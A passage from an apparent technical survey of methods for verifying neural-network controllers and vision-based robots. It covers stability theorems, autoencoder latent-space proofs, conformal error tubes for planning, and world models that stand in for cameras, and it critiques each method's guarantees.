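A slightly larger cube would remove the problem. The theorem also guarantees a stable network with the same architecture, equally perfect scores, and weights arbitrarily close to those of the unstable network. A training method that uses only the errors on the examples therefore can't distinguish the two networks. Checking a ball around each example can distinguish them, but Bastounis and colleagues warn that this may take too much computation when $n$ is large.

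They then show that a robust network may still fail on later data. For some distributions, each new example is unstable with probability $k/2^{n+1}$, where $k$ is a constant, and all $M$ examples at hand are stable with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{2^{n+1}}\right)^M$$

With $k = 1$, 20 inputs and 60,000 examples, an engineer has a 97 per cent chance of finding every example stable. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that, to minimise the risk, engineers would have to certify the network on a number of examples that grows exponentially with $n$.

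This conclusion is too strong for random failures. A failure that takes two million draws to find also happens about once in two million uses, and the bound from 3,000 trials remains correct. The result matters if an attacker can search for the unstable example or a user can't accept even one failure. The theorem also establishes only that such distributions and networks exist, not that photographs lie on the corners of a cube or that ordinary training finds the bad network.

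### Verification in the latent space of an autoencoder

A proof about a robot's path has to account for every quantity that its controller depends on. If there are 26 quantities and a verifier divides each one's range into ten intervals, it has $10^{26}$ cells to check. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, compress the quantities into a code of two numbers and do the proof on the codes. They don't know the system's equations of motion, so they learn its *latent dynamics*, a rule that predicts the next code from the current one.

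Because the encoder compresses the state, a code may not determine the next code. Suppose a cart has position $p$ and a velocity between −1 and 1, and the encoder keeps only $p$. After one second the cart may be anywhere from $p - 1$ to $p + 1$, so the latent dynamics have to return a set of codes.

The specification requires the system to reach a goal region and avoid unsafe ones. Reed and colleagues map these regions into the latent space conservatively. A latent code counts as unsafe if any unsafe state might map to it, but it counts as part of the goal only if no state outside the goal could map to it.

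The method encodes a random sample of points from a region, takes the convex hull of their codes and widens it by a margin that depends on the sample size. The widened hull contains every code of the region with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The method restricts the encoder to convex functions so that the edge of the mapped region comes from the edge of the original one, which makes sampling efficient.

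They learn the dynamics with *Gaussian process regression*, a method that returns a prediction $\mu$ together with an uncertainty $\sigma$, which is small near the training data. An extra, unobserved coordinate $c$ stands for whatever the code has lost. For the cart, it would be the velocity. In a simple form, the error bound for each coordinate of the next code is

$$|\mu(z, c) - \tilde{g}(z, c)| \le B\,\sigma(z, c)$$

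Here $\tilde{g}$ is the true dynamics, and $B$ limits how sharply it can vary. The verifier takes the full range of predictions over all values of $c$, adds the largest error, and marks each latent cell the system might enter next. If every path from a cell reaches the goal safely, so does every state whose code lies in that cell.

| System | Code | Share of the latent space proved | Time to build the abstraction |
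|---|---|---|---|
| 3 quantities | 2 numbers | 100% | 8 minutes |
| 6 quantities | 2 numbers | 100% | 30 minutes |
| 6 quantities, with an obstacle | 2 numbers | 47% | 70 minutes |
| 26 quantities | 2 numbers | 48% | 104 minutes |

Without compression, the method spent 51 minutes on the six-quantity system and could prove that it reaches the goal only from states already there.

The largest system is a simulated robot that uses a neural network to steer around obstacles. Of its 26 quantities, 24 are distance readings in different directions, like those from a laser scanner. The system is well suited to a two-number code because the obstacles don't move and the robot's position determines every reading. The learned latent space looks like a flipped map of the room. Images from a camera in changing light could not be compressed so simply.

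The stated confidence comes from the random samples used to map the regions, so it doesn't cover a wrong value of $B$. Reed and colleagues can derive $B$ from a limit on how fast the system's behaviour changes, but for an unknown system that limit has to come from prior knowledge or another estimate. They also assume enough data to learn an accurate form of the Gaussian process.

### Planning from pixels

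A robot can also choose its actions in the latent space. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes SLS², a planner that receives only colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. An encoder compresses each image to between 5 and 48 numbers, and the latent state combines these numbers with their recent changes, which carry information about motion. A learned world model predicts the next latent state after each action.

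The planner needs a bound on this prediction's error. Nath and colleagues train another network to estimate an ellipsoid describing the shape of the likely error for each state and action, then use conformal prediction to set its size. For a plan of $T$ steps, they allow a failure probability of $\delta/T$ at each step, so the chance that at least one step fails is at most $\delta$, even if the failures are related. If $\delta$ were 5 per cent and the plan had 15 steps, the failure probability at each step could be at most 1/300, which would require at least 299 calibration errors.

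SLS² computes a plan and a rule for correcting deviations from it. It also computes a tube around the planned path that should contain every latent state the robot can reach if the prediction errors stay inside their ellipsoids. The whole tube must avoid states that a learned classifier marks as unsafe and stay in the part of the latent space that has calibration data.

The theorem guarantees that the robot's latent states stay in the tube with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the errors during the plan are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues support this assumption by collecting calibration data from varied starts and goals. However, the planner chooses actions by searching for plans that score well under the world model, and some plans may score well only because the model is wrong about them. Keeping the tube near the calibration data reduces this risk but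 does not make the errors exchangeable.

The theorem does not cover two other errors. The tube calculation replaces the learned dynamics with a linear approximation around the plan, and the published proof does not account for the difference. The theorem also applies only to latent states, so the robot may stay inside its tube and still hit something if the classifier has marked an unsafe state as safe. Nath and colleagues calibrate the classifier separately, on images that break the rule.

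The simulation tests of SLS² used 35 random start-goal pairs per task. The comparison planner obeys the same constraints but does not account for prediction errors.

| Task | Rule | Kept the rule, comparison planner | Kept the rule, SLS² | Kept the rule and reached the goal, SLS² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | Keep a joint angle within 0.43 radians | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a cube | Keep the gripper below 9 centimetres | 31% | 94% | 94% |
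| Two arms with a rope | Avoid an obstacle | 69% | 100% | 89% |

The tubes clearly help on the last two tasks, but 35 trials are too few to be strong evidence of safety. Having no failures in 35 trials shows only that the failure rate is below about 8 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For the cube, where SLS² broke the rule twice, the limit is about 17 per cent. Nath and colleagues also moved a rope with real robot arms, but without the planner's safety constraints.

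### World models without latent codes

When a GAN models the camera, the verifier needs a range for latent variables that have no physical meaning, and a wide range loosens its bounds. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove these variables in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*. (Yuang Geng is not the Geng who led the work on activation patterns.) Their decoder turns the physical state directly into one 96-by-96 greyscale image. They train it on 10,000 pairs of states and images, and penalise it if the controller would act differently on the generated image than on the real one.

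The verifier computes which states the system can reach in 20 steps when the decoder replaces the camera. To extend the result to the real camera, Geng and colleagues run both versions of the system from the same random starting states. For each start, they record the largest distance between the two paths at any step, where distance is the sum of the differences in all coordinates. Conformal prediction uses these distances to set a limit $\Delta$. For a new random start, the largest distance is within $\Delta$ with 95 per cent probability, so they widen the final set of reachable states by $\Delta$.

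Recall here is the share of cells of starting states that really do lead to the goal and that the verifier proves. (The paper's text at one point describes the labels the other way round, but this reading fits the effect of the widening.)

| System | $\Delta$ with a GAN | $\Delta$ with the deterministic decoder | Recall before widening | Recall after widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0.054 | 0.022 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
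| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Pole on a cart | 1.472 | 0.093 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

Most of the proofs for the pole fail when the guarantee has to cover the real camera. This is partly because $\Delta$ combines errors in different coordinates into a single distance. The pole has to stay within 12 degrees (0.209 radians) of upright, and the verifier allows for an angle error of the full 0.093, even though that distance also includes errors in position and speed. A separate limit for each coordinate might preserve more proofs.

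The 95 per cent guarantee applies to a start drawn from the whole starting region, but the verifier reports results separately for each cell. The decoder could be badly wrong every time in 180 of the 3,600 cells for the pole, and the overall guarantee would still hold. A proof for one cell therefore doesn't give a 95 per cent guarantee for that cell.

Another version of the paper, which covers four systems, claims only that its proofs hold for the decoder, and leaves whether they also hold for the real camera to later work. It attributes 67 to 78 per cent of the looseness in the reachable sets to the decoder and the controller, and the rest to the equations of motion.

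A decoder that produces one image per state also ignores light and weather. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that such a model "has no variation to bound". They restore the latent variables, but each one represents a physical condition such as lighting, so a box in the latent space describes a range of real conditions. The state determines the geometry of the image, and the latent variables mainly adjust its appearance. The conditions may change at every step.

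Akinwande and colleagues also improve the verification procedure. With a GAN as the camera in the emergency braking system of Cai, Fan and Bak, the earlier verifier left 38 per cent of the states undecided. The new procedure settles all of them, by a proof or by finding an unsafe path. With Akinwande and colleagues' own world model and colour images, it settles more than 80 per cent.

The four methods bound different errors:

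| Method | What the learned model does | Error that the guarantee covers | Main assumption about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | Predicts the next code | Mapping the regions, and predicting one step | $B$ is large enough, and the data suffice to learn the dynamics |
| Nath and colleagues | Predicts the next latent state after an action | Predicting each step of a plan | Errors during the plan are exchangeable with calibration errors |
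| Geng and colleagues | Turns a state into an image | Distance between the real and modelled paths over 20 steps | New starting states come from the calibration distribution |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Turns a state and physical conditions into an image | None between the model and the real camera | The model is faithful under all the chosen conditions |

A one-step error bound is easier to reuse because a planner can apply it to many plans. But the worst-case sum of the errors can grow quickly along the path, as it does from block to block in Andric's theorem. Measuring the error over the whole path avoids this sum, since real errors often partly cancel. The resulting bound applies only to the controller and the number of steps used in calibration, so an engineer who retrains the controller has to collect new paths.
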